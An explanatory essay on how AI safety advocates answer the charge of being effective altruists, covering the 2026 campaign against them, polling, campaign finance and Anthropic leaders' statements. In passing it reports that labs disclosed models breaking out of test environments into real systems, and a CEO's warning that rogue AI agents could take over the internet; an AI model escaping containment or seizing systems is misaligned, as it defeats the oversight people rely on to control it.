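# How AI safety advocates answer the charge of being effective altruists

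## What the label means and what it accuses people of

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It began around 2009 with a focus on charity for the world's poorest people. Part of it later began to prioritize the risk of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, and donors connected with the movement are now among the largest funders of work on that risk.

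In American fights over AI policy, people who oppose regulation often call its supporters "effective altruists". Some of those supporters are, but many are not. Opponents use the label as a reason to distrust a person, group or bill without discussing what any of them proposes. AI safety advocates, meaning people and groups who press for rules or research to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, have tried various replies, including flat denial, publishing their donors and rewriting their bills. Whether a reply can work depends on which of three things the opponent is alleging: that advocates hold fringe or inhuman beliefs, that one donor network funds them all, or that they hide their coordination behind neutral names.

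### Where the movement came from

In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, compares effective altruism to a maths problem in which you work out which causes save the most lives per dollar, then fund those. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, writes that it spread during the 2010s on university campuses, among philanthropists and online, and that its followers gave mostly to causes such as preventing malaria and improving the lives of farm animals.

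That side of EA is still large. The philosopher Peter Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, who helped to launch the movement, puts its following at tens of thousands of people. He credits donors who follow charity evaluators such as GiveWell with sending $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. (The number of lives is GiveWell's own estimate.)

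Effective altruists who funded malaria prevention already held that a life in a distant country counts as much as a life next door. The "longtermists" among them extend this to lives in later centuries. On this view, because a very large number of people may live in the future, even a small cut in the chance of a catastrophe that ends humanity can outweigh almost anything else a donor could fund. Advanced AI looked to longtermists like a plausible cause of such a catastrophe.

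The movement then brought money and staff to AI companies. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna mainly fund and that has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Many effective altruists took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, partly because they were hopeful about what AI could do and partly because they feared that nobody would learn to control it. Critics on the right and the left both exploit the awkward fact that the movement helped to staff the companies whose products it worries about.

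The label also associates people with Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was for a time EA's standard bearer. FTX collapsed in 2022, and a US court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. Puel (2026) writes in *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?* that EA had let him hide his misconduct behind a veil of virtue. Opponents could now hold FTX money against any organisation that had taken it. In October 2026, Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, was still citing $17.9 million that Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund gave to Longview Philanthropy, in order to cast doubt on a man who worked there in 2024 and 2025.

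### The campaign of September 2026

Opponents had used the label well before that September. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026) traces David Sacks's case against EA back several years. Sacks is a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar. Earlier in 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, mocked "defective altruism" after Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, balked at the Pentagon's demand to use its AI without restrictions. Most Americans had still never heard of effective altruism.

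On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that some people who work on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Readers had some reason to take him seriously, because both companies had disclosed over the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems.

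On Saturday the 12th, the heads of four leading labs endorsed slowing AI development, all within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). At 10 a.m. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay warning that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet, possibly within six months. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m. Late that night Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he argued, their call would turn out to be either an attempt to capture the regulators or an "election-season psyop". The midterm elections were seven weeks away.

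Stocks fell, and on Monday the 14th President Trump responded with six posts on his network, Truth Social. He called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax wilder than the Russia investigation or "the Global Warming Scam", described opponents of AI as "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers", and accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel" (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026). The same day he phoned in to a technology conference in Los Angeles and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026).

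Trump never mentioned effective altruism in the passages that these reporters quoted; the Pentagon introduced the name. By Tuesday an account of the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, with a photograph of Trump raising a fist. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, says the department's seemingly unprompted post started the whole quarrel. By the 17th Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, was describing an organised effort that treated effective altruists as the enemy.

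A memo began to circulate inside the White House the following week. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, obtained it and attribute it to a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. The adviser tried to portray EA as a fringe, cultish group that "built the AI-doom pipeline", and named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the network. Neither has ever identified as an effective altruist. The memo also lists things likely to appal a conservative reader, including abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", but the adviser did not directly tie any of them to Amodei.

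On 27 September, hours before Trump and Amodei were due to have dinner, a second, separate brief was circulating. Its origin is unclear. Curi (2026), in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner*, quotes complaints about Amodei's "deep Democratic ties" and "long record of attacking Trump". In her account, the case against him is about loyalty to the president and has little to do with philosophy. That suggests the label was one of several attacks Amodei's opponents could choose from, depending on the reader.

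### The administration's reasons

Officials have an argument that predates the campaign. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future and that excessive regulation might "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also suggested that companies asking for regulation may want to crush their future competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Sacks called this a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". He also sees a larger aim behind it, a system of global AI governance, which he calls "a massive power grab by the bureaucratic state and globalist institutions". Above all, officials argue that the United States is in a race with China and that any slowdown would squander its lead. Hegseth separately accuses effective altruists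 of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission".

The China argument is serious, and Amodei concedes much of it. He wrote in his essay that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian states allows, and that Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed further. The disagreement is about how big the lead is and whether to use any of it for safety.

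It is also fair to suspect regulatory capture, since a rich company can absorb compliance costs that would bankrupt a small one. But that suspicion is hard to reconcile with what Trump himself posted on 14 September, when he asked why AI firms would want rules that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", since rules that ruined the companies would not enrich them.

An official could make all of these arguments against a trade union or a Senate committee without mentioning effective altruism. The label adds a motive, which gives listeners a reason why people who build AI for a living would say that it frightens them.

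### The charge about beliefs

The memo's author accuses EA of ranking "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and possible machine minds over Americans. Each phrase has some basis. EA charity sends a lot of money abroad, some effective altruists argue about whether shrimp are conscious, and longtermists give great weight to people who do not exist yet. Forlini adds that some members favour open borders. She also cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of respondents leaned left, about two thirds were male, three quarters were white, and the average age was 32.4. This profile makes the movement easy to caricature as a clique.

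The word "over" makes the charge misleading, because someone can believe that a shrimp's suffering matters without believing that it matters more than a child's. But effective altruists also multiply the weight they give each shrimp by the number of shrimp affected, so even with a small weight, helping a very large number of them can rank above a cause closer to home. Anyone who has read an EA web forum can therefore rebut an advocate who calls the charge pure invention.

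The better answer for most AI safety advocates is that they don't hold the views the charge describes. Coxon warned about this decade and Amodei about the next six months, so the people at risk are already alive, and caring about them doesn't require a theory about future generations. Musk, who backed Amodei's call, is an unlikely member of a left-wing sect, and so is Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter whose group Humans First has called for careful regulation of AI. Worry about AI is also far too common to be confined to a sect of tens of thousands. In one *Politico* poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity.

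Critics on the left use the label too, but their accusation is different. Gyauch-Lewis sees EA as a philosophy that Silicon Valley's rich embraced because it justified their hoarding of wealth, whereas a *Breitbart* columnist sees a "sinister globalist goal". The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 urged readers not to glorify Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon, and quoted the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who has called EA "a dangerous cult rooted in eugenics". Curi and Caputo also found a Democratic donor, with money in an AI company, who called EA's beliefs crazy and dangerous.

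This makes it harder to choose a reply, because an advocate who reassures conservatives by pointing out that the industry's biggest names agree also confirms what left-wing critics suspect.

### The charge about money

Sacks made the charge bluntly in November 2025, claiming that Open Philanthropy's funding had bought a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI (Fortune, 2025). His evidence was polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. This evidence is weak because the two publics differ in their news, their economies and what they can safely tell a pollster, so the gap alone cannot show that grants caused it.

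Coefficient Giving does fund a lot of AI safety work, and some of the organisations it funds have names that give no hint of the connection. Wang, writing in the conservative *Stanford Review*, gives the example of the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

The idea of a single donor is wrong, because Wang's own evidence includes at least two others, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Anthropic. Anthropic's money is company money, and the natural objection to it is the usual one to businesses that lobby over their own rules. Anthropic may also become the largest of the three sources. Puel cites an estimate that up to $156 billion could flow from Anthropic into philanthropy now that the company has listed its shares.

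Two kinds of organization come up often in these disputes. A super PAC is a political committee that may spend without limit on elections if it acts independently of the candidates, and it must report its donors. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a non-profit that may lobby and do some election work, and it generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly.

When a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the filing shows the non-profit's name, and outsiders may not be able to find out who funded the non-profit. Wang writes that Jobs and Democracy PAC gets most of its money from Public First, a 501(c)(4), which gets most of its money from Anthropic. Outsiders can trace this money to Anthropic because the company announced its donation.

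The charge about money does not apply to advocates these donors do not pay, but it does apply to many salaried ones, who need to answer questions about their independence rather than their philosophy.

### The charge about concealment

Here the accusation is astroturfing, in which organisers present a campaign as a spontaneous citizens' movement while they or their funders stay out of sight. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) raises it about Humans First by asking whether Kremer could be the "witting or unwitting" conservative face of a movement that effective altruists launched.

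Wang goes further and alleges a "premeditated effort" to turn the summer's events into support for a slowdown. Wang's main evidence is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July in which 1,300 employees of the leading American labs called on the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave it organisational support. Wang found that Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015 and spoke at an EA conference in 2016. The link between effective altruism and Hedley's colleague Steven Adler is weaker. Adler once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist, and donated to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

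These connections are real, and a reader of the letter would not have guessed them from the names "Guidelight" and "Encode". But the organisers know one another and share some donors, which is true of most political causes and does not show that they made a plan before the events. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident that prompted the letter, and Coxon resigned under his own name.

The letter credited both non-profits. Encode lists its supporters on its website, the Forecasting Research Institute has a page on its funding, and the rest of Wang's evidence came from LinkedIn, the EA Forum and federal election records. The people concerned had already published most of what Wang exposes, but not where a reader of the letter would see it. For an advocate facing this charge, that gap is what needs fixing.

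## How to tell whether a reply has worked

A reply has worked if the people who heard the charge end up thinking roughly what they would have thought had they never heard it. You can't learn much about their views from whether the interviewer moved on or the critic stopped posting. You need a comparison, and the kind you can make depends on the audience.

### What to measure

With voters, a reply should be judged by how much it reduces the label effect, which is the support a person, claim or bill loses when an opponent attaches the label "effective altruist" to it. A pollster can measure this by asking some people about a bill on its own and others about the same bill with the label attached. A good reply shrinks the gap between the two groups, even if it doesn't improve anyone's opinion of effective altruism.

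Legislators and their staff are too few to survey and have reasons not to say openly what swayed them, so the evidence has to come from the public record of who sponsors a bill, who votes for it and what the final text contains. The text matters as much as the vote, because a bill can pass after its sponsors have removed everything its opponents objected to. Legislators also drop provisions for reasons unrelated to effective altruism, such as cost or a governor's veto threat. The fair comparison is with a similar bill that didn't draw the charge, but often there won't be one.

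For journalists, the measure is how often coverage repeats the charge unanswered. A researcher could collect every news article from, say, one month that mentions effective altruism in connection with AI policy, and mark whether each includes the target's answer or a fact that checks the charge. Curi and Caputo's report on the White House memo would count as answered because it includes the fact that undercuts the memo's claim about the Amodeis. So would Forlini's article, which explains what the movement believes and reports its defenders' view that the attacks distract from public worry about AI.

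Opinion pieces are worth counting, but separately, because columnists don't have to offer a right of reply. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), published on 23 November, makes the money charge from the left. It also cites a recent embarrassment, the hiring of Caroline Ellison by Manifund, which raises money for EA causes. Ellison is a convicted fraudster who used to head Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Scharpf's *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (2026) followed on 5 December. The label was therefore still attracting opinion pieces nearly three months after the Pentagon's post, and an AI safety group with no connection to Manifund may have to answer for Manifund's hiring.

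The number of articles that print the charge matters, as well as the share of them that include an answer. A denial gives reporters a new reason to print the charge, so a reply could raise that share and still expose twice as many people to the label.

### How many Americans know the term

Very few Americans knew what effective altruism was before September 2026. Rethink Priorities, a think tank that publishes its surveys on the EA Forum, questioned about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. It estimated that 12% would pick "effective altruism" from a list as something they had heard of, but 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented. About 1% could clearly explain effective altruism in their own words, or up to 2% on more generous marking.

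Published figures differ so much because people claim more knowledge of EA than they have. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, an earlier post on the same forum, disputed a YouGov poll in which 22% of respondents said they were familiar with the movement. In the post's own survey of 6,130 people, 19% said they were. Only 2.6% still counted as familiar after the strictest checks, and the post suggested that even this was probably too high.

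Most people who know the movement like it. In the 2025 survey, 65–70% of them held a positive view and 20–28% a negative one. The Economist's poll of October 2026 seems consistent with this. Singer, who is hardly neutral, reports that EA has majority support among people familiar with its tenets, but he doesn't say how many people that is, so this may be a majority of a small group.

FTX does seem to hurt EA's reputation. Among people who really knew what EA was, those who had heard of FTX rated EA 4.4 on average, against 5.6 for those who hadn't. Bankman-Fried was also much better known than the movement. Twenty percent of adults said they had heard of him, while only 4% said they had heard of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). An opponent who wants voters to object to something because Open Philanthropy funds it must first explain what Open Philanthropy is.

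The bare phrase "effective altruist" therefore probably had little effect on the average voter in 2025, because the average voter had no idea what it meant. Opponents have to explain it, and so does anyone who replies. When Rethink Priorities gave people who hadn't heard of EA a short, friendly description that listed AI among its causes, 57% reacted positively and 7% negatively. Republicans were less favorable (50% positive, 10% negative) than Democrats (67% and 4%), and their opinion had fallen more than most groups' since the previous summer. So opinion on the right had already fallen somewhat more than a year before the Pentagon's post. "Shrimp over families" is unlikely to get the same response as the friendly description.

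Awareness of effective altruism was highest among men, people aged 25 to 45, people with high incomes and degrees, and graduates of selective universities, which describes many people on Capitol Hill and in national newsrooms. If the label affects anyone without explanation, it is probably these staffers and reporters, and a survey of voters would miss that effect.

### Why rising concern about AI doesn't settle it

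Many defenders of AI safety work cite polls. Forlini wrote on 23 September that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign, and cited *Politico*'s finding that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. These defenders argue that the number should be falling if the label were working.

The poll can't have picked up much of the campaign, which had barely begun. Trump posted on 14 September, the Pentagon's account had followed by the 15th, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) was already reporting the poll on the 16th. For a week, respondents had been hearing about Coxon's resignation and then the laboratory heads' call for a slowdown. A single poll also can't show growth.

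To measure growth in concern, you need the same question asked at different times, as YouGov has done. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% when YouGov asked again that November. By the end of 2024 it was 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, so concern fell for a while.

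According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. In the latest figures, from mid-September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. Nearly all the net rise was among liberals, whom the administration wasn't addressing.

That may be a success for the label, or at least for the broader case that officials had been making since Vance's speech in Paris. Conservatives saw the same news as everyone else and ended up no more worried than in 2023. But they may be following a president they support, whatever words he uses, and liberals may be reacting against him. The comparison also covers three years and ends about when the Pentagon posted, so most of the gap must have opened earlier. A few days after the post, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are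 rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, against 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. We would need earlier answers to the same question to tell whether the attacks widened that split.

Polls from after the attacks also show plenty of worry. The Quinnipiac University Poll, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found on 30 September that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. About a week later, an AP-NORC poll in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found little confidence in either party to manage AI. But when Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, the September answer (53% harm, 34% good) had hardly changed since March 2026. Neither the warnings nor the attacks seem to have changed opinion on that question.

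A more basic problem with using these numbers is that the label attacks the people who warn about AI, and a person can distrust them and still fear AI. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies. Opponents who tie safety rules to Anthropic's chief executive are linking a popular policy to a kind of person the public already distrusts. That could damage a particular bill without making anyone less afraid of AI.

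The other difficulty is that nobody can observe how concerned people would have been without the campaign, and their concern might have risen further. For the same reason, the administration can't claim credit for the conservatives who stayed calm.

### Did the label matter in elections?

An election produces a clear result, but it tests the label only if voters heard it. Judging by the advertising, many may not have.

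*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), published by the investigative outlet Bellingcat, examines more than 300 online video ad campaigns before the November midterms. It looks at two rival networks. Leading the Future opposes AI rules that it thinks would constrain innovation, and has received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), wants AI safety rules and has received $40 million from Anthropic.

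The ads often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded an ad praising Utah Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", and another calling Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's super PACs did much the same in Texas, supporting a Republican in one race and a Democrat in another with messages about Trump to suit each electorate.

Koltai's finding concerns AI and doesn't count how often the label appeared, since an ad could in principle attack a candidate's EA donors without mentioning AI. Still, an ad that avoids AI seems unlikely to use a term that few voters know and that makes little sense without that context. The people paying for these ads had every reason to use whatever moves votes, and they often chose Trump as their subject. If the ads left out the label too, the charge is mostly used in arguments among officials, journalists and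 donors.

People most often cite the Democratic primary of 23 June 2026 in New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state assemblyman who had written legislation to regulate AI. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported a few days before the vote that Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against him through a subsidiary. Groups that Anthropic partly funds had spent more than $10 million for him, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million.

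Bores lost. CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) projected a win for a fellow assemblyman.

Bores's defeat doesn't show that the money charge sank him, as an accuser might claim, because there are too many other explanations. Anthropic's millions did undercut his story, since he had complained about tech money flooding the race before it also arrived on his side. But *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) called the fight brutal and "super-expensive", and a voter who disliked all of it could easily have blamed both camps. Bores had also worked for Palantir, the data company, which was awkward in a Manhattan Democratic primary even though he said he quit over its immigration work. He had several opponents, and *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat* (Strauss, 2026) notes that New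 York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, one of the city's most influential politicians, stayed out of the contest.

The race also took place almost three months before the Pentagon made EA a national talking point. Advocates can draw a narrow lesson from it, which is that outspending the other side by several million dollars did not win Bores the race, and the spending became part of the story. Measuring the label's effect would require knowing how many voters had heard it and whether it changed their minds, which vote totals don't show.

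An attack over funding did produce a visible result in 2026, but its target was a donor to opponents of regulation. Curi (2026) reports in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after pressure from tech workers. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that had helped rally those workers, then set aside $1.2 million for ads against two Republicans and a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. Attacks on donors may work best with audiences the donor needs. The workers had some influence over Brockman because his company depends on people like them, whereas voters in Manhattan had no such influence over Anthropic.

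### The White House accord

The effective altruist label does not seem to have made the administration unwilling to deal with companies that were asking for AI safety. On 29 September, fifteen days after Trump's posts, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with him, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

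The best way to judge a reply's effect on policymakers is by what they agree to, and by that measure the "effective altruist" label seems to be failing as an attack. AI safety advocates ask for measures such as outside auditors, and Anthropic is on the list even though Trump's allies had spent September circulating attacks on its chief executive.

The agreement is weaker evidence that the label has failed because the commitments are voluntary, which is what an official who wanted to head off a law would offer. It was also made with companies, which have lawyers, lobbyists and access to the president. The label may do little harm to them and a lot to a small non-profit. If so, the administration could accept some of the substance from companies while the label helped to keep advocates at a distance.

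Many other causes were also at work that fortnight, including the laboratory heads' call for a slowdown, the fall in share prices and the polls. Without the attacks, the accord might have been stronger, or there might have been no accord because there would have been no row to settle. State bills are better evidence because they have successive drafts and recorded votes. For the accord, the signs to watch are whether Congress or the White House makes any of it binding, and whether opponents use the effective altruist label when they object.

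### An experiment that would measure it

Polls, elections and policy all lack the same thing, a group of similar people who didn't hear the label. A survey experiment supplies one by assigning respondents at random. **What follows is an illustration with invented numbers.**

Suppose a pollster asks whether people support a bill that would make AI companies pass an outside safety test before they release their most powerful models. Everyone reads the same description of the bill, but the pollster splits them at random into four groups ("arms") who read different things after it:

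| Arm | What respondents read after the description | Support (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | Nothing more | 50% |
| Label | Opponents say the bill comes from effective altruists, a fringe movement with one billionaire donor | 44% |
| Label and denial | The same, then the sponsor: "I am not an effective altruist" | 46% |
| Label and disclosure | The same, then the group behind the bill names its donors, including one with EA ties | 48% |

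The label effect is 6 points. Denial wins back 2 of them and disclosure wins back 4.

Whether those differences mean anything depends on how many people took part. The usual standard is a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of catching one that is (this second figure is the study's "power"). The two standards correspond to the constants 1.96 and 0.84, which add up to 2.8. Near 50% support, the number of people needed in each arm is about

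2.8² × 0.5 ÷ (difference)²

For a 4-point difference that gives 7.84 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0016, or about 2,450 people per arm and 9,800 in all.

With arms of that size, the margin of error on the difference between any two is about 2.8 points. The effect of the invented label and the gain from disclosure are therefore clear, but the 2-point effect of denial and disclosure's 2-point lead over denial could both be chance. Detecting a 2-point difference would take four times as many people, about 9,800 per arm, so a consultant's poll of 1,000 people is too small to show that one reply beats another by that much.

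Effects are even harder to detect within the groups that matter most politically. If 30% of the sample are Republicans, each arm has about 735 of them, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more among them. The pollster would have to recruit extra Republicans or accept that smaller differences might be missed. Testing a popular bill takes fewer people. If support starts at 86%, as it did for independent safety standards in the Quinnipiac poll, about 1,300 people per arm are enough to detect a 4-point drop.

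The label arm has to spell out the charge, because most respondents won't know the phrase "effective altruist", and it might have no effect for that reason alone. The arm should also use only one of the three charges at a time. A denial answers a charge about beliefs quite well but barely answers one about funders, so mixing them would make it impossible to tell which charge the reply had countered.

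The closest published work seems to be Rethink Priorities' 2025 survey, which is only loosely related. It showed people a friendly description of EA and asked how they felt about the movement, but not whether the association would put them off a bill. It also had no comparison group. Campaigns often test messages privately and rarely publish the results, so somebody may well already have the answer.

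If anyone runs this in public, a fifth arm would be worth the money. Its respondents would read the denial and then a true fact that casts doubt on it, such as a grant from Coefficient Giving to the sponsor's main ally. The four-arm version tests the denial unchallenged, but real opponents check, and a denial that gains 2 points at first could lose 10 when a reporter finds the grant. The pollster should also ask how far respondents trust the speaker, since an evasive answer would show up there first, and should go back to the same people a couple of weeks later to see whether they remember the charge, the reply or neither.

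## Answering the question "Are you an effective altruist?"

"I am not an effective altruist" is a claim about identity, but the person asking often wants to know something else. They may be asking about beliefs, such as whether the advocate thinks digital minds could matter as much as people, or about ties, such as who paid the advocate's salary, where they used to work, and whom they married. Most of the trouble advocates have had with this question came from answers that were accurate about identity but left a false impression about ties.

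Outsiders can hardly check whether someone is an effective altruist. EA has no leader or spokesperson, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), and it keeps no membership roll. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian non-profit, told the reporter at an EA conference that it is "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". On that view, nobody can say whether a person who has given to GiveWell for fifteen years without ever using the label is an effective altruist. Ties to EA are easier to check, because grants, pledges and job histories leave records that a reporter can find quickly.

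### Four possible answers

A flat denial ("No, and we have nothing to do with them") is short enough to be quoted in full, and for many advocates it is true. A trade union official who worries about AI and has never taken money from an EA donor should give it. It is the riskiest answer for anyone who has a grant from the movement, or a former employer or spouse in it.

"I don't use the term" is a softer answer, and so is "EA-adjacent", which describes someone who shares many of the movement's ideas, friends or funders without claiming the name. "EA-adjacent" caught on after FTX collapsed in November 2022, often among people who had called themselves effective altruists shortly before, so it now sounds evasive. But some people have honest reasons to say it. Some people in Britain who worked on EA causes avoided the name before 2020 because they thought of EA as a question rather than a group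 to join. Others agree with the ideas but dislike the culture, or left because they felt the movement's leaders had let them down.

Some also avoid the label because they fear listeners will misunderstand it. One former member compared using it to being a liberal Episcopalian and telling someone who has only ever met Mormons that you are a Christian. Avoiding the label also has a tactical benefit, because people discount the judgment of anyone who has publicly taken a side. But a listener who asked about money or jobs learns nothing about either from the answer "I don't use the term", and may notice.

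An advocate can instead admit the ties and say where they disagree. Someone might say that they took the Giving What We Can pledge as a student, that their first employer relied on Coefficient Giving grants, and that they think the movement is wrong to trust AI companies. This answer takes longer, and an opponent will certainly quote the admission without the disagreement. The disagreement also has to be real, since inventing one would be another dodge. But this answer leaves a hostile researcher with little to find.

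Advocates who openly accept the label ("Yes, and here is what it means") leave critics even less to expose, but they must then answer for everything else associated with effective altruism, including Sam Bankman-Fried and shrimp welfare. Someone speaking for a coalition or a bill's sponsor would be risking other people's credibility as well as their own.

### Anthropic's answers

Anthropic's leaders have tried the softer forms of disavowal in public. When *Wired* asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism in 2025, she said that she was no expert on it, that she didn't "identify with that terminology", and that she had the impression the term was a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps write Claude's constitution, said that she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Curi and Caputo report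 that Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews, including one with *Vanity Fair*, that he is not a member of the movement.

These answers look weak given the public record. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. He wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog, and his sister Daniela has said that he was a fan of GiveWell in 2007 or 2008, before effective altruism had a name. In 2016 he shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later Open Philanthropy. Daniela is married to Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025. Askell was the 67th person to sign the pledge, and her former husband is William MacAskill.

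Anthropic also has institutional ties to effective altruism. Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, three of the movement's largest funders, invested early. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can in theory exercise significant control over the company. In 2025 the trustees were the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a former managing director of GiveWell, and the head of a charity that GiveWell has long funded. All seven co-founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

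A former marriage is very weak evidence of what Askell thinks now, and investors may buy shares only because they expect to make money. The trustees and the pledges are stronger evidence, because the company and its founders chose them.

Effective altruists were among the first to complain. In a widely read post on the EA Forum, one writer accepted that the Amodeis were free not to call themselves effective altruists. But the writer thought it was dishonest to suggest, in a passing remark to a magazine, that the ties were weak, and foolish to be evasive about things anyone could verify. A single sentence acknowledging that EA principles motivate many people at Anthropic would have been enough. The evasion also made the writer less inclined to trust the company when more was at stake.

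One commenter responded to Daniela Amodei's answer sentence by sentence. The commenter accepted that she might not identify with the terminology, but found it hard to believe that someone married to Karnofsky was not an expert. The commenter also thought the word "outdated" was odd when two institutions that Karnofsky set up were still active, and found the couple's 2017 wedding page, which said that they were both excited about effective altruism. Others thought that quoting a wedding page was unfair. The commenter's defenders replied that a person who runs a leading AI company and had just disparaged the movement in public could expect it.

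The defence has some merit. The Amodeis never publicly took the label, so they had nothing to renounce. An Anthropic employee who does identify as an effective altruist called the company far more EA-flavoured than almost any other large company, but far less so than an EA organisation. This employee found the *Wired* quotations misleading on their own, but added that nobody looks good when a journalist is hunting for their most hypocritical remark. Another reader took the answers as a polite way of saying "I don't want to talk about this", which most people wouldn't treat as a lie. Much of the fiercest opposition to Anthropic comes from inside EA, so the company had a real disagreement to point to, though neither woman mentioned it in the lines that *Wired* printed.

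Daniela Amodei later gave a better answer. She told another interviewer that some people overlap with a political ideology without having "a political affiliation", and that this was closer to how she saw it. Most of the forum's readers who discussed this answer preferred it, although one suspected that ridicule had forced her to drop the earlier one. She was accurate about her identity and acknowledged some overlap in beliefs, but she still didn't address ties to the movement, which the interviewer listed in the same paragraph.

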